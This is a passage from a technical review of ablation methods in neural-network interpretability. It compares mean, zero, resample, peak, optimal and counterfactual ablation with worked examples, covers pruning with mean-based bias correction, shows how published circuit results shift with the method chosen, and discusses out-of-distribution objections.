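Here a is the value at the component, and m(x) and b(x) come from the rest of the network. Replacing the component's output A(x) with a constant a changes the network's output by m(x) · (a − A(x)). If m and A are statistically independent, the average squared change is:

E[m²] · E[(a − A)²] = E[m²] · (V + (a − μ)²)

The right-hand side follows from writing a − A as (a − μ) + (μ − A). The cross term vanishes because μ − A has mean zero. Since V doesn't depend on a, the damage is smallest when a = μ, which is mean ablation. Zero ablation does E[m²] · μ² more damage, entirely because it removes the offset μ.

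The independence assumption often fails because the rest of the network depends on the same input as the component. Suppose A is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and m is 0 when A is 1 and 1 when A is 3. The component's output has no effect when it is 1, so setting it to a constant 3 does no damage. Setting it to the mean, 2, gives an average squared change of 0.5, and setting it to zero gives 4.5. Mean ablation is much better than zero ablation here, but it still assigns importance to a component that a constant could replace perfectly.

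A component's total effect also passes through nonlinear layers, and Li and Janson write that the mean can then be an "arbitrarily poor" estimate. In their comparison, optimal ablation's loss gap for the median component was only a third of mean ablation's, so the linear case describes GPT-2 small poorly on that task.

### How the reference distribution changes the question

Whether information counts as constant depends on which inputs are averaged. Suppose a head writes 4 in some direction if the next word is a name, plus or minus 1 depending on which of two names it is. Its mean over indirect-object prompts is 4, so mean ablation removes only the information about which name comes next. In ordinary text, where a name might come next at 2% of positions, the mean is about 0.08. Ablating with that mean removes nearly everything the head contributes to an indirect-object prompt, much as zero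 ablation does.

Either mean is valid, depending on what the researcher wants to study. A mean over task prompts is suited to studying how the network chooses between names, while a mean over ordinary text also tests how the network comes to produce a name at all.

Wang and colleagues used a third reference distribution. Their test prompts came from 15 templates and mentioned one of two names twice, like the sentence about Mary and John. They computed the means over the same templates filled with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. They didn't average over the test prompts because every one of them repeats a name. A head that detects the repetition sends that signal on all of them, so the mean would preserve a signal the network needs to find the right answer.

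| What the head's output conveys | Mean over test prompts | Mean over three-name prompts | Mean over ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next word is a name | Kept | Kept | Mostly removed |
| A name has occurred twice | Kept | Removed | Mostly removed |
| Which name is the answer | Removed | Removed | Removed |

They also computed the means separately for each template, because the same position can hold a name in one template and a verb in another. Averaging over both would blur the grammatical information they wanted to keep.

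Taking the mean over other prompts can remove the right information but may also add some spoofing. For example, replacing a repetition-detecting head's output on a test prompt with its mean over three-name prompts signals to later layers that no name has been repeated, although other components may still signal that one has.

In Li and Janson's comparison, the choice between these two reference distributions hardly mattered on average. But the few heads that detect repetition can change a lot without much effect on an average over 156 components.

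Miller and colleagues give the example of a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known because it was compiled from a short program. At each position, it reports what share of the preceding characters are an "x". One connection conveys only token positions. These are the same in every text, so resample ablation preserves them and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes them, which makes the connection essential.

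An earlier study by Arthur Conmy and colleagues had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit but tested search methods that relied on resample ablation, so the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues also used resample ablation to define the correct circuit, all three search methods found it perfectly. Mean ablation could give either answer, because a separate mean for each position keeps positional information while a single mean over all positions removes it.

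### A mean that never occurs

Mean ablation can also make a component look important when the network uses no information from it. Suppose a component outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a later layer outputs the square of this value. The square is always 1, so the sign makes no difference. The table shows the result of each replacement.

| Replacement | Later layer's output | Squared change |
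|---|---|---|
| Mean, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| Resampled value, +1 or −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Optimal constant, +1 or −1 | 1 | 0 |

Mean ablation sets the component's output to 0, a value it never produces, and this changes the result from 1 to 0. Resample ablation correctly shows that removing the sign doesn't change the result.

If the later layer instead passed the value on unchanged, the sign would be essential. Mean ablation would again give a squared change of 1, so the score is the same whether the network uses all of the component's information or none of it.

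Transformers compute squares in normalisation layers and in the block that writes massive activations in Llama models. More generally, applying a nonlinear function to a component's mean output gives a different result from averaging the function over all the component's outputs, and the difference tends to grow with the spread of those outputs. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing activations with their means did more damage in image networks than replacing them with zeros, which may also be because the average value rarely or never occurs.

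### The most common value

If a neuron's activation is rarely near its mean, its most common value might be a better replacement. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) tested this idea, which they call peak ablation, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin. In the example with +1 and −1, this would choose one of the two values the neuron actually takes and do no damage.

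Pochinkov and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the individual numbers in an attention head's output, before the matrix that writes it into the residual stream. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, most of these neurons have activations distributed roughly symmetrically around zero. Pochinkov and colleagues say zero and mean ablation both work quite well because zero, the mean and the peak nearly coincide for such neurons. A minority of neurons have different distributions, including one with two peaks, both away from zero.

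Pochinkov and colleagues then ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10% until none were left, repeating this for three random selections. They tested two language models on 100,000 tokens of varied text, RoBERTa on the same kind of text, and the image model ViT on 1,000 photographs. The table gives the loss with 50% and 90% of the attention neurons ablated.

| Model | Intact | 50%: peak | 50%: mean | 50%: zero | 90%: peak | 90%: mean | 90%: zero |
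|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 2.24 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 3.19 | 6.33 | 6.35 | 6.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.89 | 2.35 | 2.43 | 2.49 | 6.45 | 6.87 | 6.75 |
| RoBERTa Large | 3.75 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 5.33 | 13.53 | 13.31 | 12.99 |
| ViT Base | 0.77 | 2.52 | 2.47 | 2.46 | 7.10 | 7.07 | 6.99 |

At 50%, peak ablation did the least damage in all three text models, followed by mean and then zero ablation. Mistral's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. In the image model, the differences between the three methods were not statistically significant.

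The order changes at 90%, where zero ablation did less damage than mean ablation in every model except OPT. These results mean little, because the models barely work at that point. The image model's accuracy was at most 0.5% with any of the three methods.

The differences at 50% are small next to the ninefold difference between zero and optimal ablation for the median component of GPT-2 small. In Mistral, replacing activations with zeros raised the loss by 0.60, and replacing them with peaks raised it by 0.46, about a quarter less. One reason may be that ablating half of all attention neurons destroys much information whatever the replacement. Another is that the peaks were not chosen to minimise the loss.

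Pochinkov and colleagues also tried replacing activations with ones the model produced on random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels. At 50%, these replacements did far more damage in the text models than any of the three constants. But most of these inputs are unlike ordinary text, so the result is weak evidence about how resample ablation performs with a suitable reference distribution.

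Pochinkov and colleagues chose neurons at random, so the three constants were probably nearly equal for most of the ablated neurons. Ablating only the neurons with peaks away from zero would test the idea better, and they suggest studying these neurons separately in future work.

Peak ablation of a whole head also depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, while mean ablation does not. One can rotate the coordinates of a head's output and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing what the network computes. The mean stays the same vector under this rotation, but the vector made from each coordinate's most common value can change. These values may also never occur together, since the method picks each one separately.

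### Mean outputs in pruning

Engineers who prune a network must also choose a value to replace what they remove. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLAP, which removes input channels, the individual entries of the vector that enters a weight matrix. Before pruning, each channel j contributes its value times the matrix column W(j). FLAP replaces the value of each removed channel with its mean over a set of calibration texts, so the contribution becomes a constant vector. It then adds the sum of these vectors to the layer as a bias, which preserves the removed channels' average contribution with almost no extra computation.

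FLAP also chooses the channels by how well a mean can replace them. Its score for channel j is:

score(j) = variance of the channel · ‖W(j)‖²

This is the average squared error that remains in the layer's output after mean ablation of the channel, as in the linear case above. Wanda, an earlier pruning method, multiplies a weight's size by the overall size of its input, which includes the mean. Its score is closer to the damage from zero ablation. The two scores can disagree completely, as in this example with ‖W(j)‖ = 1:

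| Channel | Squared error if set to zero | Squared error if set to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 10, standard deviation 0.1 | 100.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without a bias correction, one should remove the second channel. With one, it is much better to remove the first.

An and colleagues compared FLAP with a version of Wanda that removes whole channels. The table gives the perplexity of the pruned LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia text. The intact model's perplexity is 12.62.

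| Share pruned | Wanda version | FLAP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.12 | 14.62 |
| 30% | 38.88 | 17.62 |
| 50% | 366.43 | 31.80 |

These differences don't measure the bias correction alone. FLAP also selects channels differently and decides for each layer how much to remove.

The results depend heavily on the calibration texts, which serve as the reference distribution. *Probe Pruning* (2025) reports that LLaMA models pruned by 40% with FLAP had a perplexity of 18.5 on Wikipedia text when the calibration texts came from the same source, but 38.9 when they came from C4, a collection of web pages. The texts determine both which channels FLAP removes and what it puts in their place, so either could explain the difference.

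*Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) addresses this problem by using calibration texts from several domains. It also repeats the calibration as pruning proceeds, since removing some channels changes the activations that reach later layers. The same difficulty arises when researchers ablate many components at once with means from the intact network, because those means may no longer match what the components would output in the ablated network.

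Newer pruning methods can compensate for a removed channel with more than a constant. *COEC* (2026) computes new weights for the remaining channels so that they reproduce the layer's original output as closely as possible. This can recover information that the removed channel shared with the remaining ones, which a fixed bias cannot do. The method is useful for compression but less useful for measuring importance, because a component would seem dispensable whenever new weights could reconstruct its output from others.

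Mean replacement has not become standard in pruning. In *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models*, Barker, Paraskeva and colleagues (2026) describe bias correction as one of several ways to preserve quality without retraining. Their own method chooses a pruning pattern for each part of the model to suit the hardware. It uses Wanda's score by default, so an input with a large mean and little variation still counts as important.

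## What does resample ablation repair, and where does it fail?

A pruned network needs a constant in place of each removed part because it has to keep running without that part. A researcher who only wants to measure importance can use a different replacement on every run, taken from the outputs the component really produces. Resample ablation does this in four steps:

1. Run the intact network on the test input and record its predictions.
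2. Draw another input at random from the reference distribution, run the network on it and record the component's output.
3. Run the test input again with the recorded output in place of the component's own, and measure how much the predictions change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new draws and average the changes.

Each draw needs its own run on the test input, so 15 draws take about 15 times as much compute as mean ablation once the mean is known. McGrath and colleagues credit resample ablation to Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022. The idea of substituting activations from another input is older, and Miller and colleagues trace it to a 2020 study of gender bias by Jesse Vig and colleagues.

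### Average activation and average effect

Let f(a) be the quantity a researcher measures when the component outputs a. Mean ablation gives f(μ), where μ is the component's average output. Resample ablation gives the average of f(A′) over random draws A′. If f is linear, the two are equal. If f is curved, they differ by roughly half its curvature times the variance V of the component's output:

E[f(A′)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ · f″(μ) · V

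In the earlier example of a layer that squares an output of +1 or −1, μ is 0, V is 1 and f″ is 2, so the formula gives the difference of 1 between the two methods.

Mean and resample ablation agree only if both the network and the measure of damage are linear. Suppose the later layer passes the component's output on unchanged and the damage is the squared change. Mean ablation then gives an average damage of V, the variance of the output. Resample ablation gives 2V, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one. For example, if the output is equally likely to be +1 or −1, mean ablation replaces it with 0, so the squared change is always 1. Resampling changes nothing half the time and changes the output by 2 the other half, so the average squared change is 2, even though it only substitutes values the component normally produces. This may partly explain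 why resample ablation had a larger average loss gap than mean ablation in GPT-2 small.

### What naturally occurring values repair

Resample ablation inserts only values that have already occurred at that component, so they have an ordinary length and include any fixed offset that later layers rely on. If a component represents the days of the week as points on a circle, resampling replaces Tuesday's point with another point on the circle, whereas mean ablation replaces it with the centre, where no day lies. McGrath and colleagues add that natural activations are more likely to include the outliers that large models develop.

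Random noise doesn't have this advantage. Redwood Research points out that noise of a fixed size can push a component with small outputs far outside its normal range but have no effect on one whose outputs are much larger than the noise.

However, resample ablation can still put a natural value in the wrong place. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop in a text carries massive activations. Suppose again that this full stop is at position 12 in 5% of texts. If a researcher resamples the output of the block that writes the large values, 95% of draws remove the large value from these texts, almost as zero ablation would. In any other text, 5% of draws insert a large value at an ordinary word.

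### Redwood Research's case for resampling

Redwood Research argues that when researchers say a component doesn't matter for a behaviour, they usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task, even if later layers depend on the output's usual size or average. Resampling tests this directly because it keeps the distribution of outputs but removes the connection between each output and the current input. Inserting huge numbers would test the stronger claim that the network never uses the output at all, and almost any network would break under that test.

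By contrast, zero and mean ablation test a slightly different network, in which a constant has replaced the component. According to Redwood Research, constants take the network off its usual distribution, affect performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the network may depend on.

The effects of mean ablation can be unpredictable. Suppose a component is irrelevant to a task, but setting it to its mean, a value it never normally takes, raises the network's estimates by 1. Mean ablation would then eliminate the network's error on inputs where its estimates are usually 1 too low, and double the error where they are usually 1 too high.

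The loss of variation matters if the network has a backup. Suppose the network relies on component B, whose outputs average zero, and a backup, C, takes over whenever B outputs exactly zero. Zero and mean ablation both activate C, so the predictions barely change and B seems unimportant. Resampling replaces B's output with its nonzero output on another input, so C stays inactive. The predictions then get worse, which shows that the network normally uses B.

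Li and Janson would still give B a low score, because they ask how well the network could do without B's information, and with C available it does almost as well as before. The network uses B but can do without it, so a researcher has to decide whether the score should measure use or need.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research developed resample ablation as part of causal scrubbing, a way to test a whole explanation of a behaviour. The researcher writes the explanation as a simple computation and specifies which part of the network performs each step. The algorithm then works backwards from the output, taking each activation from another input that should give the same result according to the explanation. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

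For example, Redwood Research studied a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Suppose the explanation is that one head checks whether a sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. When the test sequence has equal numbers, the algorithm can compute the head's output from any other sequence that also has equal numbers. For components that the explanation leaves out, it can use any sequence, which is ordinary resample ablation.

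The score is 100% if the loss matches the intact network's loss and 0% if it matches the loss after randomly shuffling the correct labels. Two partial explanations of the parenthesis classifier scored 88% and 84%, and the two combined scored 72%. The combined explanation scored lower because it is more specific and so permits more replacements.

The researchers also tested a common explanation of induction, where a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". In a two-layer model, the simple version of this explanation recovered only 35% of the performance. A version that allowed information to flow along more paths recovered 86%.

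The way the algorithm draws replacements can also change the score. If several irrelevant components feed into the same step, Redwood Research takes all their outputs from one random input. Separate draws would break the correlations between those outputs, which can make the network appear to perform better than it does. For example, if two components always add the same harmful noise, either +1 or −1, their sum has variance 4. Separate draws reduce the variance to 2, so an explanation that ignores the correlation could get a higher score.

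Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it requires exact matches, which may not exist for a detailed explanation or a continuous quantity. One of its authors later wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In another comment, an author suggested that few researchers had adopted the method partly because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad, though the author thought the explanations deserved their low scores.

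### Sampling noise

When McGrath and colleagues averaged over their 15 replacements, the ablated layer's direct contribution to the preferred token's logit fell to about zero, as it should, but the effects of individual replacements varied substantially.

An average of 15 draws can still be noisy. In the earlier classifier, which relies on one component to choose between two answers, half of the replacements do no damage and half cause a KL divergence of 4.50, so the true average is 2.25. The average of 15 draws has a standard error of 0.58, and in about 30% of experiments the measured damage would be at least a third too high or too low. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 500 draws.

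These figures apply to a single test prompt. For the average damage over 1,000 similar prompts, one draw per prompt gives a standard error of about 0.07, so sampling noise matters most for claims about individual prompts.

A larger sample doesn't correct a poor choice of reference distribution. McGrath and colleagues note that a badly chosen replacement can still raise the probability of the original answer. In many of their prompts, the model has to name the sport an athlete plays. If a third of the alternative athletes play the same sport as the original, a third of the draws leave that information in place, however many draws there are.

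### Asserting a false answer

The same classifier shows why resampling can exaggerate importance even without noise. Losing the component's information accounts for only 0.64 of the average damage of 2.25. The other 1.61 comes from asserting a falsehood, and this surplus grows with the network's confidence:

| Probability of the right answer in the intact network | Damage from an even split | Average damage from resampling | Ratio |
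|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 0.64 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.69 | 3.45 | 5.0 |

The damage from an even split is at most ln 2 (about 0.69), because the component only selects between two answers, but the damage from resampling has no upper limit. Resampling can therefore give very different scores to two components that carry the same information if the network is more confident when it uses one of them.

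Natural replacement values can't prevent this kind of spoofing, because none of the surplus comes from unfamiliar activations.

The surplus can disappear when the measure is the average logit difference. In the example with 99% confidence, the right answer's logit is 4.6 higher than the wrong one's. An even split reduces this difference to 0. Resampling leaves it at 4.6 in half the draws and reverses it to −4.6 in the other half, so the average is also 0. Right and wrong replacements cancel out because the logit difference is linear in the logits, whereas KL divergence gives more weight to confident mistakes. A study that reports average logit differences is therefore less affected by this problem, provided the replacements favour both answers equally often.

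### Counterfactual ablation

Counterfactual ablation doesn't draw the other input at random. It pairs each test input x with an altered version π(x) and uses the component's output on that version:

ã = A(π(x))

The altered version keeps most of the text. The table shows how the choice of pair determines what the replacement removes, using the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

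| Change to the sentence | What stays the same | What the replacement changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary gave" instead of "John gave" | The two names, and the fact that one occurs twice | Which name is the answer |
| "Alice gave" instead of "John gave" | The first two names | Whether a name occurs twice |
| Three new, different names | The rest of the sentence | The names, and whether one occurs twice |

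Pairs like these reduce conflict with the rest of the network. A replacement from an unrelated sentence may carry the wrong grammar, topic or word positions, while other components still respond to the original. A replacement from a paired sentence differs from the original only in the names. Li and Janson think this is the main reason the method is popular. Before proposing optimal ablation, they considered the method possibly the best existing measure of deletion when suitable pairs are available.

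Pairing doesn't prevent false answers and can make them more frequent. If the answer to every altered sentence is the other name, a component that determines the answer always indicates the wrong one. In the two-answer example, the KL divergence is then 4.50 every time instead of 2.25 on average, and the logit difference falls to −4.6 instead of 0. Sentences with three different names don't favour a particular wrong answer from the original sentence, but they still indicate that no name has occurred twice.

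Good pairs are also hard to build outside narrow tasks. The sentences usually need to match token by token, so that each activation replaces one from the same position. Changing "France" to "Burkina Faso" in a question about capitals can lengthen the prompt and shift every later word. For a general behaviour, such as writing politely or predicting ordinary web text, there may be no small change that removes only the relevant information. Li and Janson write that each new task requires human ingenuity and subjective choices, and that suitable pairs may be impossible to build for some tasks.

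Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation a partial ablation because the replacement still depends on the test input. If a head indicates that a name comes next, it would do so on both sentences of a pair, so counterfactual ablation would give this function a score of zero.

### Retesting published circuits

Miller and colleagues studied how much these choices affect the evidence for circuits. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that each used a different combination of methods. The studies differed in the replacement value, in which token positions they ablated, and in whether they replaced whole outputs or single connections.

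What Miller and colleagues call node ablation replaces a head's output for every later component, while edge ablation replaces it for only one. Edge ablation is possible because each later component's input is a sum that includes the head's output, so a researcher can replace that term in one component's input and leave it unchanged in the others.

They retested three published circuits, each time ablating everything outside the circuit:

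| Circuit | Network | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Complete a sentence with the right one of two names |
| Docstring | Attention-only model with four layers | Predict the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function |
| Sports players | Pythia 2.8B | Name the sport of a famous athlete |

Wang and colleagues reported that the indirect-object circuit alone recovered 87% of the intact network's logit difference. They mean-ablated whole heads, except at the token positions where the circuit includes them. Miller and colleagues found lower scores when they instead resampled activations from sentences with three different names. The difference was statistically significant for node ablation but not for edge ablation. Scores also fell when they ignored the circuit's token positions.

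Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the scores substantially. With edge ablation at the specified positions, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the whole network did. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections, which makes edge ablation the more appropriate test. Node ablation keeps all connections between the circuit's heads, even those outside the circuit. Some of these extra connections probably weaken the preference for the right name, so removing them raises the score.

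The percentage recovered also depended on the order of the calculation. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before calculating the percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher results. Suppose the intact network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% by Wang and colleagues' method. The percentages for the individual prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

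Percentages for single prompts can also become extreme when the intact difference is close to zero, and some reached tens of thousands of percent. More generally, the indirect-object circuit matched the network on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues argue that a good explanation should have low variance as well as a good average, since very high and very low scores can cancel out in the average.

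The docstring circuit was similarly sensitive. When edges were ablated, it gave the correct answer much more often with mean ablation than with resample ablation. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who originally studied the circuit, had resampled whole heads. Miller and colleagues think they might have trusted it much less if they had resampled edges, and more if they had used mean ablation. Restricting the circuit to its specified token positions also lowered its scores considerably, which suggests that its computation at other positions is important.

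### The score that fell to zero

The results changed most for the sports circuit. Neel Nanda and colleagues had studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Miller and colleagues ablated all connections outside the circuit and counted how often the correct sport had the highest logit of the three. Accuracy fell to 0% with resample ablation, far lower than with mean ablation.

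This is worse than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. When Miller and colleagues ablated the whole network, accuracy was about 33% with mean ablation but again 0% with resample ablation. They explain that each replacement came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so the ablated connections always carried evidence for a wrong answer. This is a form of counterfactual ablation, although they call it resampling. If they had drawn athletes at random from the three sports in equal numbers, the fully ablated network would probably have been right about a third of the time.

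A circuit can score 0% even if it favours the right sport on every prompt, because the connections outside it can outweigh it. Suppose the circuit adds 3 to the right sport's logit, and the rest of the network normally adds 4. Mean ablation makes the rest treat all three sports alike, so the right sport wins by 3. With replacements from an athlete who plays a different sport, the rest adds 4 to that sport instead, and it wins by 1. If this happens on every prompt, accuracy is 0%.

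Miller and colleagues stress that their result doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact rather than to find a complete circuit. They conclude more broadly that researchers can't define the best circuit for a set of prompts without also specifying the ablation method.

### What recent benchmarks use

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the field's main attempt to standardise these tests, uses counterfactual ablation. It compares methods for finding circuits on four tasks: indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in networks ranging from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

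Mueller and colleagues give a reason similar to McGrath and colleagues'. Unlike noise or constants, counterfactual inputs set components only to values they would actually take, although those values may never occur alongside the other components' original values. They also agree with Miller and colleagues that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, for instance, the test measures how the network prefers the right name to a random name. The benchmark therefore assigns fixed counterfactuals to every prompt, so that the choice of replacement can't cause differences in score. For multiple-choice questions, some counterfactuals change the order of the answers or the letters that label them.

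The benchmark also changes the zero point of the score. With m for the logit difference, C for the circuit, N for the intact network and ∅ for the network with every component ablated, it is:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Suppose the intact network's logit difference is 4, and it might fall to −4 if every component takes its value from a counterfactual with the opposite answer. A circuit that brings the difference back to 0 scores 4/8, or 50%, on the new measure, but 0% on the one Wang and colleagues used. The new measure includes the circuit's effect in counteracting false evidence from the rest of the network. An accuracy score like the one for the sports circuit can't capture this, because it doesn't rise until the right answer overtakes the others.

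Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and combine the results into two measures. The first rewards high values of f and suits researchers looking for components that improve performance. The second penalises any distance from 100%, so a circuit that scores 150% is penalised as much as one that scores 50%. It suits researchers who want to explain everything the network does on the task, including what lowers its performance.

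Two measures are needed because earlier studies used "faithfulness" for both purposes. The benchmark includes mean and optimal ablation as baselines. It also includes a model trained to implement a known circuit, so researchers can check directly whether a method finds the right connections.

Later work often takes the same approach. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a sufficient circuit as one that reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it takes its activations from a corrupted reference run. It adds that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in behaviour and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) still cites Miller and colleagues as evidence that results depend on the validation method.

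Studies outside the benchmark use different ablation methods. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation to isolate circuits in language models whose weights are mostly zero. Its appendix acknowledges that mean ablation has known faults, but says the condition set by causal scrubbing is much harder to satisfy. Li and Subramani's 2026 study of circuits uses zero ablation for its main tests and mean ablation as a check. Faithfulness scores from these studies are therefore not directly comparable with each other or with the benchmark's.

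## How can one tell whether an ablation result can be trusted?

Almost any replacement used in an ablation creates a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. When ablation methods give conflicting scores, trusting only those that keep the network strictly in distribution may therefore mean rejecting them all.

### The objection that every ablation is out of distribution

Li and Janson base this objection on how closely the values inside a network depend on each other. Suppose a neuron's value is always the sum of two others in its layer, which are 2 and 3 on the current input, so the neuron's value is 5. If a researcher replaces it with 4, the layer contains a combination of values that no input produces, even if the neuron's value is often 4 on other inputs. They conclude that it often makes no sense to speak of an out-of-distribution problem for internal components.

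They don't measure how accurately one neuron's value can be predicted from the others. A whole attention head or MLP block may also be harder to reconstruct from the rest of the network than a single neuron.

Even if every replacement takes the network out of distribution, some do more harm than others. In LLaMA2-7B, setting the massive activations to zero ruined the model, while setting them to their means left perplexity unchanged, though strictly speaking both replacements are out of distribution. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the damage a different replacement would have avoided.

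### The same dispute about inputs

Researchers had the same debate earlier about input features. To find out which pixels or words a prediction depends on, they blank some of them out and measure how much the model's performance falls. A photograph with blank patches is unlike the training photographs, so the unfamiliar input may cause the fall, rather than the loss of information.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed removing the highest-ranked features from the data and training a new model on what remains. Because the new model is trained on data with those features blanked out, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. They repeated the training five times for each setting. However, accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023)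 criticises the method but describes it as widely adopted.

Retraining also changes the model under study. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that when replacing features changes a single trained model's prediction, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. A different model, trained on such inputs, might have reacted differently.

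Hase and colleagues still object to unfamiliar inputs, but for another reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose someone trains a model to judge the sentiment of single words, then replaces each word with a mask token that never appeared in training. The model's answer to the mask depends largely on its random starting weights and other training settings, and so does any importance score calculated from this answer.

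Their remedy is to add a second copy of each training input with most of its words removed. The resulting models were much more robust to missing words and lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average across six datasets. But this approach has to be part of training, so it doesn't help explain an existing model.

Hase and colleagues are right that the replacement as a whole caused the drop in performance. But a researcher can still separate the causes of that drop within one trained network by comparing replacements that remove the same information, as Li and Janson do.

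The concern about random starting weights applies to components too, because networks that behave the same on every natural activation can still behave differently when an activation is set to zero. Repeating an ablation on networks trained from different random seeds would reveal these differences, but this is practical mainly for small models.

Another remedy is to draw the replacement from its conditional distribution, so that it fits the rest of the input. Li and Janson mention one method that predicts a pixel from the patch around it and another that fills gaps with a generative model. This works less well inside a network, because the better a replacement fits the other activations, the more of the original information it is likely to preserve. For example, if a neuron is always the sum of two others, and those are 2 and 3, the only value that fits is 5, so the ablation changes nothing.

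### Harmless and pernicious shifts

Grant and colleagues accept that interventions produce unnatural activations and ask when this matters. In their example, the natural activations form a disc, and mixing the coordinates of two natural points can give an unnatural one. The same is true of any convex region (one without holes or dents) except a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the others, which is unlikely inside a trained network.

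They then measured how far three common methods move activations:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions.
- **Sparse autoencoders** replace an activation with a reconstruction.
- **Learned-subspace swaps** find directions that seem to encode one variable and exchange only that part between two inputs.

For each method, they calculated how far the altered activations would have to move, on average, to match natural ones, then subtracted the same measure between two sets of natural activations. All three methods clearly shifted the activations. They didn't test zero, mean or resample ablation, so the measurements don't show which of those stays closest to normal operation.

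A shift can be harmless even if the next weight matrix doesn't cancel it. For example, a later layer may respond only to whether a value is positive. Changing that value from 3 to 0.5 could create an unnatural combination of activations without affecting the output.

To show how a pernicious shift, which activates a normally unused pathway, can mislead a researcher, Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four inputs and three units:

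u1 = ReLU(0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The score is the sum of the three units. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two natural activations. The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Mean-difference patching adds this vector to the B activations to turn them into A.

| Activation | h1, h2, h3, h4 | u1 | u2 | u3 | Score |
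|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B, case 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B, case 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

After the patch, both B activations count as A, but in case 1 the positive score comes entirely from u3, which is inactive for every natural activation. A researcher who looked only at the score would wrongly think the patch had revealed how the network recognises A.

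Grant and colleagues suggest moving the patched activation to the nearest point between the natural A activations. The score then falls to zero, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from the unnatural pathway. This test is less conclusive than it seems, because the nearest point is the average of the two natural A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which itself scores zero. The correction therefore also removes the effect in case 2, which used u1, a unit that natural A activations use too.

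Another example from Grant and colleagues is closer to ablation. A layer computes h1 − h2 + (h3 + h4)/2, and h1 always equals h2 in natural activations, so they cancel. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the result is 1. Replacing only h2 with its value from the natural activation (3, 3, −1, −1) changes the result to −1 and reverses the decision. Resampling makes h2 look important, although h1 and h2 together never influence a natural decision. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but an approximate version exists in Llama models, where a late block cancels the massive activations that an early block writes.

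A shift in activations can also have no visible effect in the tested contexts but change the output in others. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant change. Ruling it out would require testing every context, so they recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting any shift that later layers don't cancel.

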